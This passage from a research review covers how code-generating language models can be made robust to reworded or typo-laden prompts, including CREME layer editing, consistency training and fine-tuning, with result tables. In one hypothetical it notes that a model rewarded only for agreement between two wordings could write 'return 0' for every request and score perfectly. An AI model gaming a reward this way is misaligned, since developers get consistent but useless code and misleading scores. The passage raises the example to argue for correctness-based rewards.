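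*Prompt Optimization for LLM Code Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further by training a separate model to choose changes to a prompt, rewarding it by the share of tests that the resulting program passes. This favours any wording that helps the program pass more tests, including wording that adds a missing requirement.

### CREME: editing one layer of the model

In *Improving Code LLM Robustness to Prompt Perturbations via Layer-Aware Model Editing*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) change the model instead of the prompt. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token, called its hidden state. Their method, CREME, looks for the layer where an altered prompt does the most damage and edits that layer.

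To find it, CREME needs one prompt that the model handles well and an altered version on which it does worse. It runs the altered prompt but replaces the hidden states at one layer with those from the original, lets the remaining layers finish the program and tests the result. It repeats this for every layer ℓ and calculates

restoration_ℓ = (patched score − altered score) / (original score − altered score).

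If the model passes 60% of the time with the original prompt, 20% with the altered one and 50% after the replacement, the restoration is 75%, because the replacement recovers 30 of the 40 percentage points lost. CREME picks the layer with the highest restoration and breaks ties by choosing the layer where the two prompts' hidden states differ most.

It then adjusts a single matrix in that layer, in up to 20 small steps, to reduce

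‖h_altered − h_original‖² + 0.1 · ‖h_new − h_original‖²,

averaged over the tokens. The first term pulls the altered prompt's hidden states towards those of the original. In the second, h_new is the original prompt's hidden state after the edit, so this term penalises changes to how the model handles the original wording. CREME needs no reference program for this step.

The researchers tested CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, each with about 7 billion parameters, on HumanEval and MBPP prompts altered with NLPerturbator's methods. They made each edit with one pair of prompts and measured the effect on other prompts with the same kind of alteration. The main comparison covered missing prepositions and a combination of dropped letters and typos. These are pass rates averaged over its eight settings:

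| Set-up | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Original prompts | 69% |
| Altered prompts, no treatment | 23% |
| Altered prompts, after the model tries to clean them up | 18% |
| Altered prompts, after consistency training | 34% |
| Altered prompts, after CREME | 37% |

The abstract gives CREME's gain as 63%, an average of relative improvements. In absolute terms, CREME reversed about a third of the drop in pass rate. That drop is unusually large because the researchers kept only prompts whose pass rate had fallen by at least 30 percentage points. Because they selected prompts with low scores, some would probably do better on a rerun even without CREME.

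CREME worked least well on sentence-level paraphrases, recovering only 16% of the lost performance, compared with an average of 30% over 20 kinds of alteration. A new sentence structure probably changes the hidden states in more varied ways than a missing preposition does, so an edit based on one example carries over less well. Finding the right layer matters less than the method's design suggests. In the main comparison, editing a randomly chosen middle layer recovered about 30%, compared with 37% for the full method.

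The edits did little harm to ordinary performance. On the unaltered benchmarks, pass@1 changed by less than 0.7 percentage points for both models.

### Training on altered descriptions

The consistency training in that comparison uses LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model. Training adjusts these matrices to bring the averaged hidden states of an altered prompt close to those of the original. Like CREME, this method needs no correct programs. But the matrices operate only on altered prompts, so the system has to identify which prompts are altered.

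The more obvious approach is to train on altered descriptions paired with correct code. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) did this in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning*, using five small open models, one of them in two numerical formats. They altered about 30,000 programming instructions in nine ways, including typos, synonyms, changes of tense and back-translation. They then trained each model on either the clean instructions or altered ones. The table shows average pass@1 on HumanEval.

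| Training | Unaltered descriptions | Altered descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1% | 6.2% |
| Clean instructions | 30.9% | 26.3% |
| Altered instructions | 29.9% | 26.8% |

Almost all of the improvement on altered descriptions came from training on unaltered programming instructions. Altering the instructions added only half a point on altered descriptions and lowered the score on unaltered ones by one point. The untrained models' drop to 6.2% is far larger than in other studies. CodeLlama fell from 29% to 3% here, but only from 22% to 19% with GPT-4o's paraphrases. Something other than the words, such as the layout of the altered prompts, may have confused the models until training taught them the format.

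The result is even weaker for paraphrases. Training on back-translated and tense-changed instructions did not significantly reduce the models' relative losses compared with clean training (p = 0.46). The smallest StarCoder model solved 20.0% of tasks whose descriptions had these sentence-level changes after this training and 18.9% after clean training, a difference of about two tasks.

### Consistently wrong, or deaf to real changes

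A model whose average score barely depends on the wording of its instructions can still write mostly wrong programs. After training on altered instructions, CodeGen-2B solved 14.2% of the unaltered tasks and 14.7% of the altered ones, so about six in seven of its programs failed with either wording.

Rewarding agreement alone can encourage a model to be consistently wrong. *SemRep* (2026) trains a model to write variants of an existing program, and rewards code that compiles and behaves like the source on a set of tests. If a developer used a similar reward for two wordings of a task, and gave full marks whenever the two programs behaved alike, a model that wrote `return 0` for every request would get a perfect score. The reward therefore also has to depend on whether the programs are correct.

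A model trained on correct examples may still learn to ignore small changes in wording if no such change in the examples alters the task. "Round each price to the nearest euro" and "round each price down to the nearest euro" differ by one word, but a price of 2.70 should become 3 under the first instruction and 2 under the second. CREME's objective has the same weakness, because it moves two prompts' hidden states closer together and includes no example of prompts whose hidden states should stay apart.

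CREME's stable scores on unaltered benchmarks and the altered test sets in the fine-tuning study would not reveal whether a model misses small wording changes that alter a task's meaning. Benchmark tasks differ from one another by much more than a word, and the alterations were all meant to preserve meaning. Akhond and Uddin collected metamorphic relations from earlier work, including one that would test for this problem: descriptions with different meanings should not produce equivalent outputs. However, it isn't one of the four relations that CMA uses to rewrite tasks.

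The MBPP tasks in which Zhang and colleagues changed one piece of logic could serve as such a test before and after training. Suppose a model initially behaves the same way on 85 of 100 paraphrase pairs and adapts its program correctly to 80 of 100 changed tasks. If training raises the number of consistent pairs to 95 but lowers the number of correct adaptations to 65, the model has become steadier partly by becoming less sensitive to the content of the request.
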